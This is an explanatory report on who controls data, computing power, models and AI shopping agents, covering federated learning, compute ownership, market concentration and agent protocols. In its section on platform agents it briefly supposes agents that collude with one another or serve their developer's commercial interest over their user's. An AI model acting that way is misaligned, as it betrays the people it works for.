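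- The first hospital sends 0.12 + 5 + 2 = 7.12.
- The second sends 0.15 − 5 + 7 = 2.15.
- The third sends 0.09 − 2 − 7 = −8.91.

The secret numbers cancel out, so the three numbers still add up to 0.36, but none of the three reveals a hospital's contribution. Practical versions also have to handle members that drop out halfway.

This protection is weaker in small networks. If the first two hospitals share what they know, they can subtract their own contributions from the total and learn the third's. An operator could do the same by inventing members. If it secretly controlled the second and third hospitals, it could subtract their contributions and learn the first's. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes scalable protection against such fake members as an open problem. Even without this subtraction, the combined update and the finished model may reflect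 patterns at particular sites, especially when there are few members (*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, 2026).

Secure aggregation also does not stop the operator from changing the model after calculating the total (*When the Aggregator Cheats*, 2026). Even if the hospitals hid their records perfectly, they could still receive an altered model. Cryptographic checks on the server's work exist, but they still require a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters.

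Another option is to remove the server. Members then exchange parameters directly with a few neighbours and average what they receive, and over many rounds their models can converge. *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* (2023) explains that what each member sees depends on the shape of the network. If three hospitals are connected in a line, the middle one becomes a hub without being appointed, because it receives updates from both others and can cut them off from each other. Avent and colleagues add that someone still has to choose the model and the algorithm and fix problems when training fails. The members can make these decisions together, but removing the server doesn't guarantee that they will.

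### Google's return to central storage

In the original design of federated learning, the training data never left the phone. Google's newer system for Gboard, its Android keyboard, uploads that data in encrypted form. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) still call this federated learning in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, using a definition that now depends on who controls the use of the data instead of where the data is.

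Before uploading anything, the phone checks a policy that lists the programs allowed to process its data. A key service releases the decryption keys only to those programs. Both the service and the programs run in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading their contents. Google records the policies and programs in a public log so outsiders can inspect them. In the old system, outsiders could, with effort, examine the software on a phone, but they could not verify what happened on the server.

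The programs also apply differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the finished model would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. In Google's tests, an English model trained this way limited leakage three times as strictly as its predecessor, with no measurable loss in typing performance. Training took three weeks instead of two months. A Japanese model learned from data on 17.8 million phones, up from 8.5 million under the old system, partly because phones had less work to do and rarely failed to finish it.

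Moving the data to the centre may therefore have protected it better. Users still have to trust the processors, which have known security weaknesses. Google has so far trained only small models this way, with up to 10 million parameters. Google also chooses what to train and writes the programs. A phone's owner can refuse to take part, but cannot send the same data to a competitor's program.

### What an agent learns about its user

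AI agents collect data as a normal part of their work. *Open Protocols Can Prevent AI Monopolies* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) uses the word "context" for the information about users and their projects that helps an agent give useful answers. It describes a "context flywheel" in which conversations and uploaded files improve the results, better results attract more users, and more users provide more data. The growing store of context also makes it harder for each user to leave.

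How much a user loses by switching agents depends on the kind of data. An agent stores past conversations and details such as the user's writing style, and few users could recall all of it for a new agent. When Moure and colleagues wrote in July 2025, OpenAI did not let other developers read the memories stored in ChatGPT, even if the user agreed.

Connected accounts are in principle easier to move, because email and calendars usually stay with the services that host them and a new agent can connect to the same accounts. But an agent protocol can only carry data that a service chooses to expose. Moure and colleagues found that services often expose files and posts but withhold the behavioural profiles they build from them. Meta, for example, used people's Facebook and Instagram history to personalise its own chatbot but did not offer other developers the full profile.

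Usage data is the hardest kind of data to take when leaving a service. An operator can see which suggestions people accept, correct or ignore, and use this to improve the service for everyone. Someone who leaves could take at most their own part of that record, which would be of little use without everyone else's.

Suppose an agent is worth 10 units a month to a long-standing user and 7 to a new user, whom it knows nothing about yet. An equally good competitor would also be worth only 7 to the long-standing user at first. To match the old agent from the first day, a competitor would have to be more than 40 per cent better. The disadvantage shrinks as the new agent learns, so a user who looks far enough ahead may accept a few worse months. Good data portability, if the old operator allows it, could remove most of the disadvantage at once.

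France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, also warns in its July 2026 opinion *AI agents* that stored histories make switching harder and could lock users in. It puts the combined market share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84 per cent. That share alone doesn't show lock-in, and neither the authority nor Moure and colleagues measured how many users stay because of their history.

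Some evidence also suggests that newcomers can overcome a shortage of data. Moure and colleagues report that Cursor, an AI code editor, went from no revenue to more than $100 million a year in 18 months while competing with companies that had far more user data. The French authority considers access to good data less of a barrier for specialised agents. General-purpose assistants probably benefit more from data about many parts of a user's life, and companies that already run email, search and phones have a head start in collecting it.

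Better privacy would not remove the operator's advantage. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that gathers information about how people use generative AI, while hardware protection keeps Google from reading individual records. Google still learns what its users want from AI, information its competitors don't have.

### What shops no longer see

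When people browse an online shop, it can record what they search for, which products they compare and what they leave in the basket. If an agent compares the products and buys one for them, the shop may see little more than the order. The agent's operator can see the whole search, including what the customer rejected at other shops.

The French authority warns that shops lose access to behavioural data when purchases go through an agent, and that their service could suffer as a result. A shop that never learns why customers reject a product will find it harder to improve its range. It may then need the agent's operator to tell it what customers want. The operator could sell this information as an additional service, and the shop would have another reason to keep working with that operator.

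This is mostly a prediction so far, since shoppers in France could not yet make purchases inside an agent when the authority issued its opinion. It estimated that less than 5 per cent of shops' traffic comes from agents, but that this share could reach 20 to 25 per cent by 2030. At the current level, a shop can still learn about its customers from the rest of its traffic. Losing that information would be more serious for a small shop with few direct visitors.

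### When governments join their databases

Governments can legally require people to provide data, so their agencies already hold records that companies would have to persuade people to share. Combining these records gives an office, or an AI system working for it, a fuller picture than any single agency had. In March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, which directed US federal agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records as far as the law allowed. It also called for designated officials to have full and prompt access to those records. The stated aim was to find waste and fraud.

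Courts have disagreed over how much of such access to allow. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, which Trump had set up to cut spending, see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued, after a lower court had blocked most of that access.

In April 2025 the US government agreed on a procedure for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to request taxpayers' addresses from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). American law keeps tax records confidential but allows some disclosures for criminal investigations. ICE asked for about 1.28 million addresses, and in August the IRS supplied roughly 47,000. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the policy in November 2025, finding that the sharing was probably unlawful. In another case, Judge Dabney Friedrich had refused in May 2025 to block the agreement, and an appeals court upheld her decision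 in February 2026.

The address transfer did not require a central database. One agency sent a file to another, which could use it for a purpose that taxpayers had not expected when they filed their returns. A powerful agency can therefore collect data even in an arrangement that looks like a federation, if it can make very large requests and keep the answers.

Estonia's X-Road, in use since 2001, lets agencies exchange records without a central store. Each member runs a gateway called a security server. When a benefits office needs to check someone's address, its security server sends a signed and encrypted request directly to the population register, whose server checks that the office has permission and returns the answer. Both servers log the exchange. Estonia's Information System Authority runs a central server that lists the members and gives their security servers the information they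 need to verify one another, but the records do not pass through it.

The agency that holds the data decides which members may use it and for which services. In many of the registers, Estonians can also look up who has consulted their data. An AI system that searched across the registers would need permission for each one, and its requests would appear in the logs.

X-Road still has a central operator that could remove a member or refuse to admit one. The technology also can't stop a parliament from giving one ministry access to everything, or an agency from saving the answers it receives until it has its own large copy of the data. It does let each agency refuse a request, and it records when an agency agrees to one. These protections work only if someone is willing to refuse and someone else can read the logs.

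### Approving uses, checking them and leaving

Control of a hospital network depends on more than where its records are kept. Suppose a technology company runs the server, owns the finished model and rents it to the hospitals. The company could turn a model for reading scans into one that predicts which patients will be expensive to insure. A hospital that objected could leave, but it would lose access to the model it had helped to train.

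In the other network, most of the hospitals must approve a new use. Every member may keep and use the latest model, and the server's software is open source, so the hospitals could hire another company to run it. The company that runs the server does the same technical work as in the first network but has much less power over the members.

Federated averaging makes it fairly easy for members to keep the model, because the server sends them a copy in each round. A hospital that leaves may need only the legal right to keep using its copy. In Google's newer system, training happens on the server and the results go to whoever runs the job. If hospitals adopted that design, outsiders could check more of the process, but a hospital would have no copy of the model unless the agreement entitled it to one.

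Members may also control only some of these steps. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* distinguishes decisions about how a network stores data, how the data circulates and what models learn from it. It finds that projects such as Serpentine's Choral Data Trust give creators a say over storage and circulation, but no comparable control over learning. Keeping the original files on their own systems offers members limited protection if they cannot influence what the model is for.

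Taxpayers and patients often cannot leave, so they depend more on who can approve new uses of their data and who can check those uses. Timing also matters, because data is hard to take back once another body has a copy. The IRS handed over the 47,000 addresses about three months before Judge Kollar-Kotelly suspended the policy.

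## Who controls the computing power and models that linked systems use?

A hospital that leaves a joint network with its copy of the model still needs machines to run it on, and a few companies own most of those machines. A few companies also supply most of the models, but the leaders in that market change often and cheaper alternatives are nearly as good.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google owned about a quarter and Meta roughly a tenth. Without Meta, the other four owned about 61 per cent, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft together probably held less than the two-thirds that Stead and Hobbs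 report.

This market isn't highly concentrated by the standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle held 12 per cent each and many small owners held the rest, the index would be about 25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 1,157, well below the American threshold of 1,800.

Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by the H100's rate and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance depends on the task, so two fleets with the same total may not be equally useful.

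Epoch AI assembles these figures from company disclosures, press reports and analysts' estimates, and they have gaps. Epoch puts a significant minority of chips in a category called "Other". The figures leave out chips smuggled into China, and some data centres that Epoch attributes to one company have several investors. Epoch also mostly counts chips when their maker reports the sale, which can be months before anyone switches them on. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

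Epoch's ownership figures stop at the end of 2025 because the data for early 2026 were not yet final. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' capital expenditure rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Their fleets are therefore still expanding, but the spending figures don't show whether they are expanding faster than everyone else's.

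### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI's ownership figures count chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers used in December 2025, whoever owned it. These estimates include research, training and running models for customers.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
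|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are especially uncertain because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which adverts to show. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 per cent of world capacity if 16 million were running and 51 per cent if 12 million were. Epoch judges that the five probably used less than half.

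OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, so they rent machines to their competitors. When chips are scarce, they could give their own laboratories priority or ask for a higher price when contracts are renewed. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. According to Epoch, OpenAI receives part of the revenue from those machines but has no operational control over them.

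Companies that rent out computing power also depend on the AI developers that rent it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to xAI, and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and few other customers could use all of it. Both developers have also added suppliers, with OpenAI signing contracts with Google and Amazon, and Anthropic with CoreWeave.

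Having several providers of computing power helps customers less when all of them are full, because a provider without spare capacity is not an alternative. In the simple hub model, a second hub raised each member's share of the gains from a half to two-thirds, but only because both hubs had room for everybody. Epoch reports that the price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. It also estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows three- to fourfold.

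Anthropic depends heavily on Amazon for computing power. At the end of 2025, a single Amazon campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, most or all of it for Anthropic, which would be over 40 per cent of Anthropic's estimated total. If Amazon ended the arrangement, Anthropic would have to find that much capacity elsewhere in a tight market and probably adapt its software to different chips, because the campus runs on Amazon's own Trainium2. Amazon has little reason to end the arrangement while Anthropic pays, but both companies negotiate knowing how hard the capacity would be to replace.

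The leading developers' share of the world's computing capacity may grow quickly. In an example from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent between them and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world total triples. Their share would then double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 per cent in five. Epoch presents this as a naive illustration, since growth would probably slow as the two ran out of other people's capacity to take over. If the hyperscalers still owned most of the machines by then, a few developers would be renting from a few owners, and smaller customers would have to compete with those developers for the remaining capacity.

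### Training one model at distant sites

Smaller owners would depend less on the hyperscalers if they could combine their machines. This is difficult for training, because the chips working on a model normally exchange results after every step. Developers therefore put the chips in the same building and link them with very fast connections.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters over ordinary home connections, which upload about 60 megabits per second, would take roughly 5,000 years. Training would need about 235,000 data exchanges, each taking about 8 days.

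*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed a way for training sites to exchange results much less often. The method is a variant of federated averaging, intended to reduce communication rather than keep records private. Each site trains its copy of the model between exchanges, often for hundreds of steps, and then calculates how much each parameter has changed. The sites average these changes to update the shared model.

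Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0 and two sites move it to 0.8 and 0.6. The differences are 0.2 and 0.4, which average 0.3, so simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.7. DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. If the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it ends up a little below 0.7.

With eight groups of chips, Douillard and colleagues matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In Epoch's example, this would cut the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and the time needed from 5,000 years to about 10. That is still too slow, so later projects also compress the data they send.

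More sites also make training less efficient. Epoch estimates from later tests that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing power by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern held at 10,000 sites, which nobody has tested, a training run would need about six times as much computation as it would at one site.

### Small owners and large ones

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) identifies two groups that could use these methods: hyperscalers with data centres in several places, and communities that train models together over the internet. Hyperscalers have the easier task because they can buy better connections.

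Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a training run that would use 10 gigawatts of electricity, more than any single power plant in the United States can supply. The plan spreads the work over 23 sites in the eastern half of the country, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Each link would carry 100 million times as much data per second as the home connection above, so the sites could exchange results after every step without needing DiLoCo. Google has already split the training of one Gemini model across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

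Large owners have another reason to want looser connections. In a fleet of a million chips, some are always failing, and one failure can stop all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, divides the chips into groups that never wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, using eight independent groups instead of one raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 80 per cent, though the physical experiments used only thousands of chips.

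Small owners have also made progress. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave without permission. Each participant trained for 30 steps between exchanges, then sent only the 64 largest values out of every 4,096. Sending fewer values, and using 14 bits instead of 32 for each, made the messages about 146 times smaller. Participants saved what they had left out and added it to later messages.

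The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6 per cent for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres and released in 2023. The comparison is loose because the two models learned from different data, but it suggests that a pooled training run can roughly match what a large company could produce about three years earlier.

Lidin and colleagues call their Covenant-72B training run the largest of its kind, but it was small by the standards of the leading developers. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations in a training run as 6 × parameters × tokens. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³. Epoch's estimates imply that xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or around 1,000 times as many. Newer commercial models may have used more.

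Participants also needed expensive equipment. Each participant in DiLoCo and its descendants must hold a full copy of the model, so Lidin and colleagues expected them to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each. At Epoch's price of about $3 million for a 72-chip server of that generation, eight chips would cost roughly $330,000. *Agora* (2026) describes a system that people with much cheaper machines can join, because it cuts the model into stages and gives each participant only one stage. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters at 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional data centre. By the same rule of thumb, training Grok 4 took nearly 20,000 times as many calculations.

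The two designs also differ in what participants can take with them when they leave. Covenant-72B is open-weight, so anyone can take the finished model and run it elsewhere. In Agora, nobody holds the whole model, and a participant who leaves has only a fragment that is useless alone. This stops any one participant from taking the model, but they also have to use it together unless they agree to assemble and publish it.

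Parts of Covenant-72B's training were also centralized, even though membership was open. A program called a validator scored participants' updates and chose which ones to include in each round, so whoever runs it can influence whose work is used. The validator tested whether each update improved the model and whether it helped more on the data assigned to that participant than on other data, which makes copying someone else's work harder. Participants also exchanged their updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare.

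Epoch calculated in December 2025 that pooled training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest commercial runs. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in five and a half years. The latest runs suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, a pooled run that finished in November 2024. That is about fivefold growth a year over 16 months, although two runs are weak evidence of a trend.

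Epoch doesn't expect pooled training to catch up this decade, mainly because its organisers will struggle to attract enough machines. If the five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, everyone else still owns about 5.8 million, more than three times what OpenAI used. But those owners include other cloud companies, Chinese technology firms and xAI, and most already have profitable uses for their chips. A pooled project would have to pay them as much as their current customers do, unless volunteers or governments supplied the machines.

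Training methods such as DiLoCo remove the need to put all the chips in one place, but training a frontier model still takes a very large number of chips. At the frontier, these methods therefore help large owners more. Small owners can use them to train a useful model without renting a hyperscaler's data centre. They would still need machines to run the model, and serving a popular model can cost far more than training it.

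### What the 84 per cent counts

France's Autorité de la concurrence estimates that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the worldwide market for AI agents in May 2026. Its opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), attributes the figure to the market research firm Sensor Tower and cites a news article. Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) describes Sensor Tower's measure as a share of the monthly users of AI assistants. Gizmodo gives the individual shares as 46.4 per cent for ChatGPT, 27.7 per cent for Google's Gemini and 10.3 per cent for Anthropic's Claude, a total of 84.4 per cent.

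The figure therefore measures how many people use an assistant, not how much they use it or pay for it. Someone who tries Gemini once a month because it came with their phone may count as much as someone who works with it all day. A business whose software sends millions of requests directly to a model may not be counted.

The three companies also reach people through other firms' products. Perplexity's search engine and the code editor Cursor both offer Anthropic's models, so some people outside the 84 per cent still depend on one of the three. The individual shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 3,000, far above the American threshold. Akimitsu's score for the use of leading models is much lower, at about 1,150, because measured concentration depends heavily on what is counted.

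### How strongly the models compete

Open-weight models limit what the leading developers can demand. Epoch finds that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on its capabilities index. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025 and is now about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If OpenAI stopped serving a company, that company could switch to an open-weight model roughly as capable as the best closed model of four months earlier.

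The company would not need its own data centre to run an open-weight model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that some open-weight models had more than 20 providers. In the simple hub model, a member who can choose among 20 interchangeable hubs keeps 20/21 of the gains, or about 95 per cent. This protection will last only if developers keep publishing new open-weight models. They can't take back the ones people have already downloaded, but those will gradually fall behind.

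Demirer and colleagues studied how businesses buy access to AI models, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud and from OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects programmers to hundreds of models. The leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its place for only a few months. None of the ten models used most there at the time of the study had existed ten months earlier. Anthropic, Google and xAI were each the leading developer there at some point in 2025.

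The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports similar movement. It counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Eight had a model with the best available quality for its price, up from two developers three years earlier. Developers typically kept that position for only a few months. The OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, particularly because a few companies control chips and cloud services.

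The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Demirer and colleagues found that models as good as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper. Customers haven't saved nearly that much because they keep moving to better models, so the average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant. Agents also use many more tokens than chatbots. The Autorité de la concurrence cites an estimate that a chatbot's answer cost 4 cents in 2023, while a complex agent task costs about $1.20 in 2026.

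Open-weight models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they accounted for less than 30 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter. Some customers may have paid more for closed models because they needed qualities that the tests don't measure, such as reliability in a particular task. Others may not have got round to switching.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily customers switch, because its customers have chosen a service designed to make switching easy. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) puts OpenRouter's share of the market for running language models at just under 1 per cent. Demirer's study has four authors, three of whom also had positions at Microsoft or Amazon, which both sell access to models.

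### Changing shares and the cost of leaving

Three companies can hold 84 per cent of a market and still compete fiercely. If ChatGPT and Gemini swapped market shares next year, the three companies' combined share would still be 84 per cent, but ChatGPT would have lost 40 per cent of its share. A company that expects rivals to take its customers has to keep improving its product.

But a company can lose market share without losing any customers. Suppose an assistant has 60 of a market's 100 users and keeps them all. The market doubles, and 33 of the 100 new users choose this assistant. It now has 93 of 200 users, so its share has fallen from 60 per cent to 46.5 per cent. ChatGPT's fall below half of the market might reflect people leaving, newcomers choosing other assistants, or both. Market shares alone don't show which. When new users are plentiful, companies may compete hard for them even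 if existing users find it very difficult to leave.

More direct evidence suggests that many businesses stay with one model. Demirer and colleagues found that the proportion of firms using more than one model rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to about 50 per cent in mid-2025, but most of these firms sent over 90 per cent of their requests to a single model. They interpret this as experimentation, not lasting use of several models. Because they counted models rather than developers, a firm that used two of OpenAI's models would count as using more than one, although OpenAI could cut it off from both.

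A backup model can be valuable even if a firm rarely uses it. A firm that sends 5 per cent of its requests to a second model has already built the connection and knows how well the model works. It could probably move the rest faster than a firm that had never tried an alternative, if the second supplier had enough capacity.

Customers also seem slow to react to prices. Demirer and colleagues compared the same model at different providers and estimated that when one provider raised its price by 10 per cent, its usage fell by slightly more than 10 per cent. If the offers were identical and switching were effortless, almost all of its customers should have left. But providers differ in speed and reliability. The estimate also covers only short-term reactions and doesn't fully separate the effect of prices on demand from the effect of demand on prices.

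How hard it is to switch models depends on how a customer uses them. A company that only asks for translations may need to change a few lines of code. One that has tested and adjusted a complicated agent around a particular model may have to repeat much of that work, and a person who has used the same assistant for years may lose its memory of them. The Autorité de la concurrence finds that people and businesses often use several agents side by side, which reduces lock-in, but that technical limits make it hard to move data and functions between them. It considers businesses that build agents on another company's model most dependent when they reach the model through the developer's own connection. A business that runs an open-weight model itself is less dependent.

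The software people already use also influences which agent they use. Microsoft includes Copilot in Office, Google includes Gemini in Android, and Meta includes its assistant in WhatsApp. A user can open another assistant, but it may not work as smoothly with their documents or messages. OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless become two of the three largest providers without owning an office suite or a phone operating system.

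Companies can change models without changing cloud providers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all offer Anthropic's models alongside those of other developers. A company that replaces an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one on Azure still pays Microsoft, and its files and security settings can stay where they are. Even intense competition among developers may therefore not make it easier to leave the cloud company that runs their models.

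## Who decides when AI agents act and trade for people?

A shop that can change its AI model and cloud provider still has to reach customers, and some customers now use AI agents that search for products, compare them and may eventually pay. People used to make these choices themselves, but now agent developers, phone makers, shops, payment networks and the groups that write technical standards make some of them.

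### The choices behind one purchase

Suppose a shopper named Elena asks her phone's assistant to buy a washing machine for less than $500. Companies will have made several choices for her before the machine arrives.

She probably uses the assistant that came with the phone. Companies that answered a consultation by France's Autorité de la concurrence said phone makers favour their own assistants, for example by letting them respond to a spoken keyword or use more of the phone's sensors. Phone makers can choose to share these advantages. Samsung lets users call Perplexity's assistant by saying "Hey Plex", and press reports in March 2026 said Apple planned to open Siri to services other than OpenAI's.

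The assistant then has to find shops. If it searches the web, it depends on a search engine and on the pages that shops let it read. If it uses a direct connection, it finds only the shops that have set one up. With Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, a shop publishes a file that describes what its systems can do. With OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shop has to apply to a programme and submit its catalogue (PPC Land, 2026).

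A search engine usually shows about ten links, but an assistant may name only a few machines. This saves Elena from reading dozens of pages, and she can ask for more options. But she can't easily tell why the assistant picked those machines, or whether its developer earns anything from the sale. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026, while Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude free of them. An advert beside an answer doesn't necessarily change the answer, but Elena has no simple way to check whether it did.

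The shop also chooses whether to deal with the assistant. Amazon has blocked several companies' agents, so the best offer for Elena may be at a shop that her assistant cannot use. Other shops instruct visiting agents to read and obey their terms of sale.

When the assistant pays, the shop needs to know that the assistant is acting for Elena and that her permission, which she may have given days earlier, is still valid. Visa introduced a protocol in November 2025 that helps shops tell genuine shopping agents from malicious bots, and Mastercard and American Express have launched their own systems. If shops come to rely on these checks, a payment network could stop an agent from buying anything by declining to vouch for it.

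Some of these choices can last for years. If Elena tells the assistant to reorder washing powder every month, it may keep buying the same brand even after a cheaper one appears. The French authority warns that a biased first recommendation could persist in this way.

Elena can overrule much of this by installing another assistant, asking for more offers or making the payment herself, but each takes some of the effort she wanted an agent to save her.

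### Platform agents and agent advocates

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes agents by whom they serve. A platform agent belongs to a company that runs a digital platform, or hopes to, and acts in that company's interest. An agent advocate acts only for its user, and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. The two might well recommend the same washing machine to Elena, but they would differ if the platform agent's developer earned a commission on the second-best machine.

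The distinction comes from a more general account of intermediaries. An intermediary may represent one side, as a lawyer does, or go between two, as a matchmaker does. It may serve its client or itself, and it may just pass on messages or set the terms on which the two sides can deal. Kapoor and colleagues describe today's platforms as self-interested go-betweens that set the terms. They expect platform agents to be more powerful than the platforms' websites, because an agent has information about its user from many kinds of task and gives the user fewer chances to look at other options. Real agents can fall anywhere between the two types.

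Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents by default, for four reasons:

- New technologies tend to take the shape of the economy they come from, and platform companies dominate the digital economy.
- These companies already have users to whom they can offer an agent, and whose feedback and work records help to improve it.
- They have spent billions on AI models and want a return.
- Challengers want to take the incumbents' place rather than abolish it, and incumbents will try to buy or undercut them.

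These are good reasons to expect platform companies to build the leading agents, but weaker evidence that the agents will serve users badly. A developer that earns its money from subscriptions has a reason to keep subscribers happy, especially if they can leave. But this protects only users who notice bad advice, and Elena will never see most of the machines her assistant rejected.

The objection that agents will remain too unreliable or expensive for most people to use has become less convincing since Kapoor and colleagues took it seriously in 2025. ChatGPT's users used outside tools through one common protocol 98 times as often in August 2026 as in January, according to ITmedia's *「MCPの知識を証明する」認定資格がスタート* (2026). People may also prefer platform agents, which are convenient and have large security teams behind them. Kapoor and colleagues answer that even some of the expected harms would justify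 moving towards advocates as far as is feasible and safe. Their answer doesn't settle whether Elena would be better off with a loyal agent that is worse at its job.

It is also unclear whether anyone can build a reliable advocate. Developers can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow its user's interests, and a company that starts with a loyal agent may turn it into a platform agent once it has enough users. Kapoor and colleagues reply that agents can work across existing platforms, so a small company with a capable model could start without anyone's permission. They also want governments to support open models and stop platforms from blocking agents. The worry that a company will change course is harder to answer, but open-weight models help because, if its agent became disloyal, a competitor could offer a loyal one that ran on the same model.

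Finally, advocates would not prevent fraud or stop agents from colluding with one another. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but still call advocates a Pareto improvement on platform agents, meaning some people would gain and nobody would lose. That claim seems too strong, because the platforms would presumably lose revenue.

### How agents reach tools and one another

An agent advocate would need to work with many companies' systems, and the protocols from Anthropic and Google make this much easier. A shop that wants to offer its catalogue through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) runs a program called an MCP server, and a purchase might begin like this:

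1. The server sends the agent's application a list of its tools, such as a product search that needs a category and a maximum price.
2. The application shows these descriptions to the AI model.
3. The model picks the product search and fills in "washing machine" and "$500".
4. The application sends the request to the server, perhaps after asking Elena for permission.
5. The server returns a list of machines, which the model reads before it decides what to do next.

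Google's Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets agents find one another, exchange information and work together across different systems, according to the Linux Foundation. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and address. Another agent can read the card, send the first agent a task and receive the result, without seeing the first agent's memory or being told which model it runs on. Elena's assistant might use MCP to search the shop's catalogue and A2A to arrange a delivery time with a courier's agent.

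Common protocols save a lot of work. To connect ten agents to ten shops separately, programmers have to build 100 connections. With a shared protocol, they only have to add support for it once to each agent and each shop, or 20 times in total. People can also switch agents more easily, because the shops' side of the connection still works if the new agent also supports the protocol.

### Who governs the protocols

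Anthropic and Google no longer own these protocols alone. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation to take charge of MCP and two other projects. It started with eight leading members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A, which the Linux Foundation already looked after, joined the new foundation in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026).

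Members pay for different levels of influence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page gave these terms in spring 2026, for organisations that already belonged to the Linux Foundation:

| Level | Yearly fee | Voice in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board; limited to eight members, with no places left |
| Gold | $200,000 | May nominate someone for election to a shared board seat |
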